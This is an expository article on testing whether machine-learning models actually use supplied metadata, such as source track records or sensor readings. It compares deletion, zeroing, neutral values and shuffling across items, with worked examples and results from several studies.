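# Zeroed and shuffled metadata: testing whether a model uses the context signals it is given

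## What it means for a model to use a supplied signal

AI models often receive metadata (information about an item) along with the question. A model that reads chest scans may get the patient's age and the scanner's settings; a language model that answers from web pages may get each page's date and its source's track record. Metadata included in the input to inform the answer is called a supplied signal, and the slot it occupies is called a field. People who add a field usually assume the model takes it into account. To test that assumption with a replacement test, an experimenter deletes the metadata, sets it to zero or swaps in metadata from other items, leaves the rest of the input alone, and checks whether the answers change.

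Suppose a language model receives two conflicting reports, one placing a shipment in warehouse A and the other in warehouse B. Each report carries a tag showing its source's past accuracy, which is 7 correct reports out of 8 for the first source and 4 out of 8 for the second. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) uses 500 test scenarios built around conflicts of this kind. An 85% score on such questions wouldn't show whether the model weighed the tags. It could get the same score by believing whichever report it reads first, if the better source comes first in most of the prompts, or by favoring longer, more specific reports, if the better source writes those.

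### Four claims that sound alike

The weakest claim is that the input contains the signal. Anyone can check this by reading the prompt, which is worthwhile because software that assembles long prompts sometimes drops a field.

A stronger claim is that the model can report the signal when asked. Many models correctly identify the source with the better record nearly every time, but this does not show that they use the record in their decisions. Zhang and colleagues found models that identified the better source almost without error, but when the two records were swapped, these models' choices ranged from unchanged to fully reversed.

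A model's stated preference between sources can even be the opposite of the one its behaviour shows. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting facts about invented people and places, and measured how far the probability of an answer moved once each fact carried a source label. They then asked the same models which kind of source was more credible. Of the 195 combinations of model and source contrast, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but stronger in 139, and significantly favoured the opposite source in 38. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found a similar mismatch in older models. The models' ratings of how convincing paragraphs were had little to do with which paragraph the model's answer agreed with when two conflicted.

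Instead of asking the model, researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance, on trials where the model had given a wrong one. The information was present in the network, but the output did not reflect it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts a more general finding by Elazar and colleagues from 2021 that how well a probe reads a property does not track how much the property matters to the task. Testing whether the property matters therefore requires removing it and observing the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from the same finding.

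A model uses a signal on an item if changing the signal's value, with everything else fixed, can change the model's answer. If f(q, m) is the model's answer to item q with metadata m, then the model uses the metadata on that item when f(q, m) ≠ f(q, m′) for some other value m′. This definition does not specify how the change happens inside the model or whether it is sensible.

That last question belongs to a separate claim, that using the signal makes the answers better. The warehouse case shows that a model can use the signal consistently and still answer badly. Assume that the shipment is in one of the two warehouses, that the sources err independently, and that the tags are a fair guide to how often each source is right. When the sources disagree, exactly one of them is correct. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 7/8 × 1/2 = 7/16; the chance of the reverse is 1/8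 × 1/2 = 1/16. So a model that always sides with the source with the better record is right in 7 conflicts out of 8, while one that tosses a coin is right in half. If the tags are out of date and the two sources have since traded their accuracy, the same model, using the tags in exactly the same way, is right in only 1 conflict out of 8. Zhang and colleagues caution that stronger reliance on a cue in their own measurements does not have to mean better decisions, and their record-swapping questions have no correct answer to score against.

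Replacement tests, which zero or shuffle the metadata, give direct evidence about whether a model uses it. To show that using it helps, an experimenter also needs questions with known answers, a comparison of accuracy with and without the signal, and some reason to think that the test metadata is about as trustworthy as the metadata the model will receive later.

### Interventions, conditions and shortcuts

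An intervention sets a field to a value the experimenter chooses, regardless of its natural value. This produces a counterfactual pair, two versions of the same item that differ only in that field.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses such pairs with restaurant reviews in place of metadata. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 real reviews to change one aspect, such as the food from good to bad, while keeping the others the same. With the originals, this gave 15,089 texts. For each review, the effect of food on a rating model is the model's output on the good-food version minus its output on the bad-food version. On average, the prediction of a BERT language model trained to predict star ratings rose by 1.90 stars when the food went from bad to good, and by 0.75 when the noise level did. Human raters' scores rose by 1.84 and 0.72. The model therefore used each aspect about as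 much as the reviews warranted, which its accuracy alone could not have shown.

Metadata is easier to edit than a review because it sits in its own slot, but the edit still never isolates a variable completely. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that a change to a text prompt always changes a variable together with the words that express it.

Most replacement tests compare two or three runs over the same items. In the true condition, every item carries its own correct metadata. In the blanked condition, the experimenter deletes the field, fills it with zeros or gives it a neutral value, such as "record unknown" for both warehouse sources. In the shuffled condition, each item carries metadata from another item, so the warehouse question might get a 3/8 and a 6/8 that belong to a question about the date of a meeting. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (2026) describes the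 same kind of shuffle, applied to evidence passages, as a paired intervention, in which only the attached material changes while the question and its correct answer stay the same. Shuffling has its own weaknesses, since an item can receive metadata much like what it lost, but it keeps the values realistic.

These runs are often meant to expose a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the test set without the reasoning that the test was meant to measure. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well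 on new images with the same layout, but when the experimenters move the shapes, it does no better than guessing, because it has learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more images with the original layout cannot show whether the network uses one of these rules or recognizes the shapes.

In the warehouse case, the corresponding shortcut is to believe the first report, which ignores the tags altogether. A shortcut can also use metadata. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that used a signal but learned little about pneumonia. It learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

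### Why natural differences are not enough

A test without interventions would take less work. Every item in a test set already has some metadata, so one could run the model once, sort the items by their tags, and check whether the model sides with the first source more often when that source has the better record.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a very simple example of what goes wrong. A function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, returns the first and ignores the second. In the data the two inputs are always equal, so the output always matches the second input and appears to depend on it completely. If we instead set the second input by hand and let the first vary as before, the output averages 1/2 whichever value we choose, and the apparent dependence disappears. In the warehouse case, the first input corresponds to which report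 comes first, and the second to which source has the better record. If the dataset always lists the better source first, a model that always accepts the first report will side with the better source on every item without using the records.

The general form needs one piece of notation, the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which marks a value that someone has set as opposed to one that someone has observed. Let Y be the model's output, m the value of the field and r the rest of the input:

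Observing m: E[Y | m] = Σ E[Y | m, r] · p(r | m)

Setting m: E[Y | do(m)] = Σ E[Y | m, r] · p(r)

Both sums run over r and differ only in their weights. Observing m averages over the kinds of input that naturally come with it, so anything associated with the metadata gets mixed into its apparent effect. Setting m averages over all inputs, regardless of the metadata they came with. The two averages are guaranteed to agree when the metadata is independent of the rest of the item, which is rare. For example, reliable sources tend to write differently from unreliable ones, and sicker patients may go to different scanners.

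Matching can correct some of this. Abraham and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the effects that their edited reviews had established. A method that used another real review with the right labels on food, service, ambiance and noise did better than a plain difference in averages between reviews with good food and reviews with bad food. But that method relied on labels for the main things that decide a restaurant's rating. Nobody has a comparable set of labels for a prompt with two reports in it, and an experimenter who can edit the tag doesn't need them.

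Natural differences are still useful for forming hypotheses. Wan and colleagues first correlated features of web paragraphs with how often each paragraph won, and found that for most models, paragraphs more similar to the question won more often. They then edited the paragraphs. Adding an opening line that stated which question the text was about raised its win rate substantially, while adding scientific references had a neutral or negative effect. They compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end, since almost any edit might shift a few answers.

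### Two early versions of the test

The shuffle test predates today's language models. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) used it to measure how much each input mattered to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote. Each tree trains on a random draw that leaves out about a third of the records. Breiman shuffled the values of one input in those left-out records, ran the records through the tree and collected the votes. The measure, which became known as permutation importance, was the percentage increase in the error rate over the unshuffled data. With the voting records of 435 members of Congress on 16 issues, shuffling one vote tripled the forest's error in telling Republicans from Democrats.

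On the diabetes data in the same paper, shuffling ranked column 2 as the most important and column 8 next. A forest with column 2 alone had an error of 29.7%, and adding column 8 lowered it only to 29.4%. Breiman attributed this to column 8 carrying some of the same information as column 2. The full forest relied on column 8 but could probably have done nearly as well without it, so the forest's use of the column didn't show how much the column improved accuracy.

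Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, later generalized the measure to any model as the expected loss with the variable switched between observations, divided by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the loss doubles. They stress that the ratio describes one particular model, since another that predicts equally well may rely on entirely different inputs. Showing that dates are informative, or that some other model uses them, does not establish whether a given model uses its date field.

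Elliott (2018), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, applied the idea to systems that translate image captions from English to German with the image as an extra input. Elliott shuffled the images among 1,014 English sentences five times and recorded the average difference in translation quality between the right image and a wrong one, using Meteor, which scores a translation against a human reference.

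| System's way of using the image | Meteor, right image | Meteor, wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the representations of the German words | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Sets the decoder's starting state | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Attends to regions of the image | 55.0 | 53.3 |

Of the three systems, the one with the best score did equally well with the wrong images, and the one whose score dropped the most with them had the worst score. Elliott counts only one of the three as sensitive to the swap. The data may partly explain this, because the human translators who produced the German captions had not seen the images.

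Breiman and Elliott both measured lost performance, but a model's answer can change without its performance dropping. One of Elliott's examples is the translation of a caption about two cyclists crossing a street on a breezy day in California. Given the right image, the region-attending system added that it was evening, which the caption does not mention, and scored 35.3. Given a wrong image, it left out the evening and scored slightly higher, at 35.6. The image changed the translation, so the system used it, but the score barely changed.

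## Blanking the signal: deletion, zeros and neutral values

Blanking a field is meant to withhold its value from the model, but whatever replaces the value, even a gap, can itself affect the answer.

Suppose a model decides whether a batch of vaccine is still usable. The vaccine must stay between 2 and 8 °C, and the prompt contains delivery notes, an expiry date and the line "Fridge temperature: 11 °C". The right answer is to discard the batch. An experimenter can blank the temperature in at least five ways to test whether the model uses it.

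### Five ways to blank a field

Deleting the whole line removes both the value and the reminder that storage temperature matters. It also shortens the prompt and moves up everything below the line. A language model handles this easily, because a prompt without a temperature line is still an ordinary prompt. A classifier with a fixed number of inputs can't have one deleted, because it needs a number for each. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, point out that images have the same problem. Experimenters can't delete a pixel, so they make it black.

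Deleting a signal may also not remove all the information it carried. If the delivery notes mention a power cut, the model can infer that the fridge was probably warm. It can also supply a value from memory, such as the birth year of a famous patient. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) compares eleven ways of filling gaps in tables, including five language models. The language models did less well on private or specialised data, which suggests that they fill gaps partly with what they learned from the internet.

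Keeping the name with an empty value ("Fridge temperature:") preserves the reminder and nearly all of the layout. But the line looks like a mistake, and a model may try to correct it. If the next line is "Doses: 40", the model might read 40 as the temperature.

Writing "unknown" avoids that confusion but adds a claim that nobody knows the value. A careful pharmacist might throw away a batch whose storage temperature is unknown. A model that ignores actual temperatures but gives more cautious answers when it sees the word "unknown" would change its answers under this test and appear to use the readings. The word is familiar to any language model, but a smaller model whose training data had a number in every record may never have encountered it.

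Replacing a value with zero keeps the format and almost the same length, and it is often the easiest option to program for networks that take numbers. It also has problems that need a separate discussion below.

Replacing each value with the average over all items, say 6 °C, keeps the format and usually stays within the range the model was trained on. It removes the differences between items, as intended, but it also gives every fridge a normal reading, even one that was too warm. The input doesn't change for batches that really were at 6 °C, while the batch at 11 °C now has a temperature that indicates it is safe rather than spoiled. An average can also be a value that no item has. If half of the units are fridges at 4 °C and half are freezers at −20 °C, the average is −8 °C, which is wrong for both. Fields with categories, such as the name of a hospital, have no average.

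### Why zero is risky

In the vaccine example, zero is a real temperature, so an experimenter who sets the field to zero to remove the temperature has instead supplied a different one. A model that reads "0 °C" and answers that the batch may have frozen is using the field correctly. The same problem arises with the track records of the warehouse sources. A record of 0 correct reports out of 8 is very bad, and it gives more information about a source than no record would.

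Zero can also be a code for missing data. Some loggers might write 0 when somebody unplugs the probe. A model trained on data from such loggers could learn that 0 means "no reading" and fall back on the delivery notes, in which case zero is a good value for blanking the signal.

Zero may also lie outside the range of the model's training data. Suppose a simple model was trained on fridges between 3 and 14 °C, where warmth was the only danger. It computes a risk score of 0.5 × (T − 8), where T is the temperature, and discards the batch if the score is positive. The score is 1.5 at 11 °C and −1.5 at 5 °C. At 0 °C it is −4, so the model is more confident in keeping a batch that may have frozen than in any decision about its training data. Replacing the temperature with zero has produced a correct discard in one model, a sensible fallback in another and a confident error in this one, although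 all three use the temperature.

The meaning of a zero also depends on when the experimenter inserts it. Programs often standardise numbers before a network receives them, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of spread). If temperatures average 6 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a zero inserted before this step reaches the network as −3, an extreme value, while a zero inserted afterwards represents the average, 6 °C. Two experimenters who both report that they "zeroed the field" may therefore have run quite different tests.

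A standardised zero is also ambiguous, because a genuine reading of 6 °C looks identical to a missing one. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem when estimating sentiment from three parallel streams of data. The system records which values are present, keeps that record separate from the numbers, standardises the values, and then fills the gaps with zeros.

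### When blanks push every answer the same way

Sridhar and colleagues describe how blanked inputs push a model's predictions towards one particular answer, which they call missingness bias. This is worse than an unfamiliar blank only making the answers more random. In their example, an image model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but switches to "healthy" when they black out unrelated parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. The bias towards "healthy" persists even when they avoid blacking out the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

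They measure the lean by comparing how often the model gives each answer on blanked and on intact inputs:

bias = Σ p_blank(c) · ln( p_blank(c) / p_intact(c) )

The sum runs over the possible answers c, and p is the share of inputs that get that answer. If a model calls 50% of the intact scans healthy and 80% of the blanked ones, the bias is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. If the shares stay the same, the bias is zero.

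For metadata, this number can mislead. It stays at zero if equal numbers of answers flip from "discard" to "usable" and from "usable" to "discard", even if many answers flip. A large value may also reflect a real effect, because if the model discarded a third of the batches on the basis of their temperatures, blanking the temperatures should change the shares. A cleaner check is to blank a field that cannot matter, such as an internal reference number, in the same way. If the answers shift just as far, the blank itself is probably responsible.

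Sridhar and colleagues sort the existing remedies into more realistic replacement values, retraining on blanked inputs and changes to the model's design. They add one that needs less computation, which leaves the model unchanged and fits a small linear correction to its output scores so that its answers on blanked inputs match its answers on intact ones as closely as possible. On medical images, exam questions and tables, the correction reduced the bias and often did as well as or better than the methods that need more computation. It suits explaining predictions by blanking many features in turn, which is their purpose. In a test of whether a model uses a field, it could remove part of the evidence, because it does not separate shifts in the answers caused by the blank itself from shifts caused by the loss of real information.

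### Blanking at test time and retraining without the field

The tests so far blank a field in the input to a model that has already been trained. One can also train a second model without the field and compare the two. This avoids giving a model unfamiliar input, but it measures something different. Blanking at test time shows how a particular model's output changes when a value is removed, while retraining shows whether a model can do as well without the field if it can learn to use other information. For example, a model may depend heavily on temperature readings even though one retrained without them performs adequately using the delivery notes.

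Blanking a signal at test time can hide a model's dependence on it if the experimenter looks only at accuracy. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) deleted a tag that had marked the right option throughout training. Their models still got 72–78% of the questions right, even though they depended almost completely on the tag when it was present.

Retraining can also mislead, as it did in machine translation. Standard systems translated one sentence at a time. Newer ones scored better after adding a context encoder, a second network that read the preceding sentence. In *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether the context explained the improvement. They trained some systems with the real preceding sentence, some with random words and some with one fixed sentence. They scored the translations with BLEU, which counts how many word sequences a translation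 shares with a human one.

The Chinese-to-English system scored 18.0 without a context encoder. In one of the two designs tested, adding an encoder and giving it the real context raised the score to 19.4. Giving the encoder random words or the fixed sentence instead raised it to 19.5. The added encoder improved the score, but its input made almost no difference.

Li and colleagues concluded that the context encoder worked mainly as a source of noise during training, which kept the systems from memorising a small dataset. Two further results support this conclusion. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is also meant to limit memorisation. With stronger dropout, the plain system rose to 19.7, while the other three reached only 20.0 to 20.3. Li and colleagues also switched off the context encoder at test time in English-to-German systems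 trained with real context. The score stayed at 31.0 in one design and rose from 30.7 to 31.1 in the other, both above the plain system's 30.2.

When a model trained with a field outperforms one trained without it, the gain may come from the components added to handle the field rather than from the field's contents. Training a third model with the field filled with meaningless values controls for this.

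In *A Case Study on Context Encoding*, Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2023) also found that English-to-German systems scored about the same with real and with random context. They then tested the systems on German pronouns, whose correct form often depends on an earlier sentence. Systems trained on real and on random context both got 46% right. Appicharla and colleagues argue from the pattern of results that the context encoder does learn something about the surrounding text, but the evidence is thin. Every system had the correct preceding sentences during the pronoun test, so the equal scores don't show whether any of them would have done worse with the wrong ones.

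*Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Cumin and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss where Li and colleagues found none. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to work out which resident had triggered a sensor, such as a pressure mat on a couch. The prompt included the layout of the house, a description of each sensor and some rules about where people can be. They then removed all of this, replaced the sensors' names with arbitrary numbers and retrained the model. Accuracy fell from 0.824 to 0.789 on one dataset and from 0.773 to 0.756 on another. A much smaller network that had never been given the descriptions scored 0.792 and 0.728.

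On the first dataset, the metadata seems to account for the language model's whole advantage over the small network. On the second, most of the advantage remained, but only about four of that dataset's 21 recorded sessions went into the test set, so a difference of 0.017 is weak evidence. The average error in counting the residents changed much more, rising from 0.261 to 0.632.

These results are reasonable evidence that the metadata helps a model that trains with it. Chen and colleagues removed the layout, the rules and the names all at once, so the results don't show which part helps. They also didn't train a model with wrong metadata in the same places, such as the floor plan of a different house, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on the metadata being correct.

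### Removing one field at a time

One way to rank the fields in a prompt is to remove them one by one and compare how much performance drops. Durgapraveen, Sivasankaran and colleagues (2025), in *EXL Health AI Lab at MEDIQA-WV 2025*, did this with a system that drafts replies to patients' questions about wounds, using a prompt that could include seven attributes of the wound. They scored the drafts with deltaBLEU, a version of BLEU that compares a reply with several expert replies and gives more weight to the better expert replies.

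| Fields in the prompt | deltaBLEU | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4.476 | |
| None | 3.786 | −0.690 |
| All but anatomical location | 3.960 | −0.516 |
| All but wound type | 4.014 | −0.462 |
| All but tissue colour | 4.021 | −0.455 |
| All but drainage type | 4.254 | −0.222 |
| All but signs of infection | 4.384 | −0.092 |
| All but drainage amount | 4.962 | +0.486 |
| All but wound thickness | 4.976 | +0.500 |

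Removing all the fields lowers the score by 0.690. Removing only the location lowers it by three quarters as much, while removing only the thickness raises it by 0.500. Perhaps some fields really help the model and others harm it. The seven changes from removing one field at a time add up to −0.761, close to the −0.690 from removing them all. That is roughly what we would expect if the fields had separate effects, but it could also be a coincidence.

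Durgapraveen and colleagues suggest that wound thickness and drainage amount add noise or ambiguity, noting that the experts who labelled the wounds agreed less often about these two fields. But the experts agreed least about anatomical location, and removing that field hurt performance the most.

A more basic problem is that we don't know how much the score varies by chance. The whole dataset has only 477 cases, and the table has no error bars or repeated runs. If the system picks its words partly at random, two runs with the same prompt will also give different scores. DeltaBLEU is also sensitive to wording. A version that copied the style of similar past replies scored 13.04, against 5.70 for the version built on metadata, but three language models acting as judges slightly preferred the metadata version on average.

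The table is therefore reasonable for choosing which fields to test again, but it is weak evidence that wound thickness misleads the system. It also provides no evidence that the system ignores the field. If the gain of 0.500 is real, removing the field changed the replies, so the system was using it and it made the replies worse.

### Comparing blanks, and blanking in steps

Every blank has side effects, so one precaution is to try several and see whether they agree. Liu, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Surprise*, tried three on a model that is given a conversation and then picks the photo one of the speakers has in mind. The model receives both words and photos as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content. At test time, without retraining the model, they replaced either the word embeddings or the photo embeddings with zeros, random numbers or the average embedding.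 Normally the right photo was among the model's top ten choices 41.8% of the time. With each replacement, this fell to between 0 and 1.3%, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the task is impossible without both parts. If every photo has the same embedding, they all get the same score and no model could find the right one. Such ties probably also explain why replacing the photos with zeros or averages gave 0%, which is worse than guessing. Different blanks are most likely to disagree when the model can still answer without the missing input, as it usually can with metadata. If replacing the metadata with "unknown" changes a third of the answers and deleting it changes hardly any, the model may be reacting to the word.

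Another approach is to remove information in stages. Yu, You and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLinker*, predict which AI models have test results on which datasets, partly from written descriptions on Hugging Face. They worried that the descriptions revealed the answer. At the first level they removed only the scores. At the second they also masked dataset names, at the third the type of task, and at the fourth anything that identified a particular model or dataset, along with phrases typical of leaderboards.

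Their main method uses the network of links between models, datasets, papers and code, and its accuracy hardly changed across the four levels. Language models that relied on the text did worse as more of it was removed. Between the second level and the fourth, their average precision, which measures how well they rank true links above false ones, fell from 0.820 to 0.738. The correlation between their yes-or-no predictions and the truth fell from 0.615 to 0.419.

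Masking details in stages shows more precisely what a model relies on than a single deletion does, but the order affects the result. The effect measured for the last detail is only what it contributes once the others are masked, and a dataset's name may still be inferable from the description of its contents. Yu and colleagues treat the masked details as possible shortcuts. Some may be, but a model's name can also be a fair clue to its purpose, and the drop in accuracy is the same in either case.

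## Shuffling the signal between items

Shuffling avoids the main difficulty with blanks, which is finding a neutral value. In the vaccine example, every prompt still contains a real fridge temperature in the usual format, but it belongs to another batch.

### The procedure

Take N test items, where item i has a question q_i, metadata m_i and a correct answer y_i.

1. Run the model on every item with its own metadata and record the accuracy.
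2. Draw a random permutation π of the numbers from 1 to N and give item i the value m_π(i). Change nothing else.
3. Run the model again and score its answers against the same correct answers y_i.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with K different permutations and average the K accuracies.
5. Subtract that average from the accuracy in step 1. The result is the shuffle drop.

Step 3 deliberately counts some sensible responses as errors. If a batch that was really at 5 °C now has a reading of 11 °C, the model should discard it based on the new prompt, but the scoring marks that as wrong. The test depends on these errors because a model that ignores the field would not make them.

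Each permutation gives a slightly different drop, so *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measures, recommends several repetitions. The number of repetitions, K, also limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 shuffled runs, the true run can at best rank first out of 21, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes for a similar shuffle of labels.

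Fisher and colleagues pair each item with the metadata of every other item, so the result doesn't depend on a random shuffle. This takes N(N − 1) runs, or 249,500 for 500 items, which is practical for a small statistical model but rarely for a language model. Twenty permutations of the same items take 10,000 runs.

A shuffle keeps the field's format, its overall mix of values and its total length across the test set. A single prompt may get a little longer or shorter, which can matter if the field is a free-text description of a source. Shuffling separates values from their items, which breaks two links. The temperature was linked to the correct answer and to the rest of the prompt, such as a delivery note about a power cut. The test needs to break only the link with the answer. The main objection to the method is that breaking the other link as well can produce prompts that make no sense.

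### Values that match by chance

A simpler problem is that many items may get back the value they already had. Suppose the vaccine prompts include a field for the temperature unit. A reading of 40 means a safe 4.4 °C if the unit is Fahrenheit, and a spoiled batch if it is Celsius. If half of the loggers use each unit, a random donor has the same unit as the recipient half of the time, and shuffling leaves those prompts unchanged.

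In general, let p_c be the share of items with value c. An item with value c is equally likely to receive the value of any of the N items, so it receives c again with probability p_c. Since a share p_c of the items start with c, the expected share that stays unchanged is

s = Σ p_c · p_c = Σ p_c²

Let A be the model's accuracy with the right value and B its accuracy with a changed one. Then

shuffled accuracy = s · A + (1 − s) · B

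shuffle drop = (1 − s) · (A − B)

Now take a model that is right on 90% of items with the right value and on 30% with a changed one.

| Values in the field | Unchanged items | Shuffled accuracy | Shuffle drop | Drop ÷ (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, equally common | 10% | 36% | 54 points | 60 points |
| Two, split 50/50 | 50% | 60% | 30 points | 60 points |
| Two, split 90/10 | 82% | 79.2% | 10.8 points | 60 points |

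The model depends on all three fields equally, but the raw drop for the first is five times the drop for the last. Dividing each drop by 1 − s corrects this. Ranking fields by their raw drops tends to put those with one dominant value too low.

The correction assumes that B is the same whichever value replaces which. An experimenter can check this by reporting the changed items separately. In a test set of 1,000 prompts, 900 in Celsius and 100 in Fahrenheit, a shuffle changes about 180. About 90 go from Celsius to Fahrenheit and 90 the other way, so Fahrenheit prompts make up half of the changed items. If Fahrenheit prompts are harder, the changed items will score lower for that reason alone. A fair comparison uses the score for the same items in the true condition, not the 90% for the whole set.

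Another remedy is to draw donors only from items with a different value. In the 90/10 case, no permutation can do this for every item, because 900 Celsius prompts need a Fahrenheit donor and there are only 100. The experimenter has to reuse some donors, and the overall mix becomes 10/90. A model that sees one prompt at a time cannot detect the new mix. But nine tenths of the changes now go from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it is worth reporting the results for each direction separately.

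Shuffling a numerical field rarely gives an item the exact value it had before, but often gives it a close one. Replacing 11 °C with 12 °C doesn't change the right decision, so a model that uses the temperature perfectly will give the same answer. A low shuffle drop may therefore mean that the donors' values were too similar to the originals.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Suppose a hospital's prompts contain a patient's age and the doctor's notes. Shuffling the ages between prompts can pair a pensioner's age with notes about a girl's school sports injury. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions similar mismatches, including retired children and people who finished school before they were born.

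Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, argue that such tests mostly measure how a model behaves where it has had little or no training data. In one of their simulations, two inputs x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated, and the outcome is x₁ plus random noise. x₂ has no effect of its own, but within the training data it predicts the outcome almost as well as x₁, so a random forest splits on both. When a shuffle combines a low x₁ with a high x₂, the splits on x₂ raise the prediction, which makes x₂ look important. The predictions of a hundred neural networks trained on data of this kind varied far more away from the data than close to it, and this variation also made the shuffled input look important.

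The same effect can change the ranking of features on real data. Hooker and colleagues used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important under the ordinary shuffle but mattered little when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data, presumably because the season and month gave the new forest much of the same information.

How serious the objection is depends on what the experimenter wants to know. The ordinary shuffle is clearly a poor guide to which inputs are informative about bicycle rentals. The objection is weaker when the experimenter wants to know whether a particular model uses an input. The forest in the simulation does respond to x₂, even though it would do better not to. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the average squared change in a model's output under an unrestricted shuffle is zero only if the model does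 not depend on the input at all. However, the dependence may appear only on inputs that the model will never receive. Some impossible records do occur in practice, such as when clerks mistype ages, and it is useful to know what a model does with them.

Shuffling is also harder to interpret with language models because they can detect contradictions. Given notes about a primary-school pupil and an age of 71, a model that relies on ages in ordinary records might treat this one as a typing error and ignore it. Another model might refer the patient to a specialist because the record looks unreliable. The shuffle would understate the first model's normal use of the field and overstate the second's.

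### Shuffling within matched groups

The usual reply to the objection is to shuffle only among similar items. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) describes a 2008 scheme by Strobl and colleagues that permutes a feature only among records that agree on all the other features. The hospital could swap ages only between patients on the same ward, so that children get other children's ages. In the more general terms of *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), this keeps the feature's relationship to the other inputs and breaks its association with the outcome.

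With *xplainfi*, the experimenter chooses which features to match on, from none, which gives the ordinary shuffle, to all the other features. For the ages, matching on the ward alone may be enough.

Exact groups are hard to form for numerical inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues start from a method that predicts the field from the other inputs, shuffles the prediction errors between items, and adds them back to the predictions. If the rest of a record suggests an age of 8 and the borrowed error is +2, the new age is 10. This can still produce impossible values, such as an age of −2 from a predicted age of 1 and an error of −3. Their improved version uses ranks instead of raw values, so every new age falls within the observed range. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between inputs follows a Gaussian copula, which may not be true of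 real data.

*Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) used matching outside medicine. It trained a small network to reproduce the decisions of language-model agents, partly from numerical summaries of the agents' written analyses. The control gave each agent the summary of another agent from the same date and round, so the content still fitted the day's events. With the swapped summaries, the network scored 4.5 points lower when it predicted the next decision from the recorded history, and 0.5 points higher when it had to build on its own earlier predictions. The experimenters retrained the network on the swapped summaries, so these figures do not show how much a network already trained on the correct summaries relies on them.

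Matching lowers the measured reliance on a field when the other inputs partly predict it. Consider a linear model that multiplies the field x by a weight β. Hooker and colleagues show that an ordinary shuffle raises the average squared error by about 2β² · Var(x), where Var is the variance. A shuffle that respects the other inputs raises it by 2β² · Var(x | rest), which counts only the variation that the other inputs cannot predict. For two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.9, that variation is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the total, so the measured reliance on x falls by about four fifths even though the model uses the same weight in both tests.

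If the other inputs determine the field completely, every matched group contains a single value. The shuffle then changes nothing, and the drop is zero even if the model relies on the field for every answer. *Importance measures derived from random forests* similarly notes that the scheme may miss redundant features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that matching changes what the measure means and, in the worst case, invalidates it.

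Chance matches also become more common, because matched items resemble each other. Suppose two values are equally common overall, but split 90/10 in one half of the items and 10/90 in the other. An ordinary shuffle leaves 50% of the items unchanged, while a shuffle within each half leaves 82% unchanged. For the model in the table above, the drop shrinks from 30 points to 10.8, even though the model is the same. The experimenter therefore needs to calculate s within each group. Small groups are also a problem. *Learning to Read Out* matched words on frequency, length and several other properties, and one of its controls had to relax the match whenever a group was empty.

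Running both kinds of shuffle gives more information than either alone. *TRIP* (2025) compares them on simulated data with known dependencies between features. Independent features got similar scores from the two shuffles, while dependent ones scored much higher with the ordinary shuffle. This also happened with two features that were dependent but uncorrelated, so checking correlations can't rule the problem out. If both shuffles of a field cause a large drop, impossible combinations are an unlikely explanation. If only the ordinary shuffle does, the model may be reacting to strange records, or it may be using the field for information also available elsewhere in the prompt.

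### One field, a whole record, or the values within an item

An experimenter also has to decide how many fields to move at once. If each report in the warehouse example has a source name, a track record and a date, moving only the track record tests that field, but it can pair a poor record with a source well known for being careful. Moving all three fields together keeps them consistent and tests whether the metadata as a whole matters, but doesn't show which field is responsible. *Importance measures derived from random forests* describes the same choice in genetics, where one scheme shuffles all the variants in a gene together and then gives each variant the group's score.

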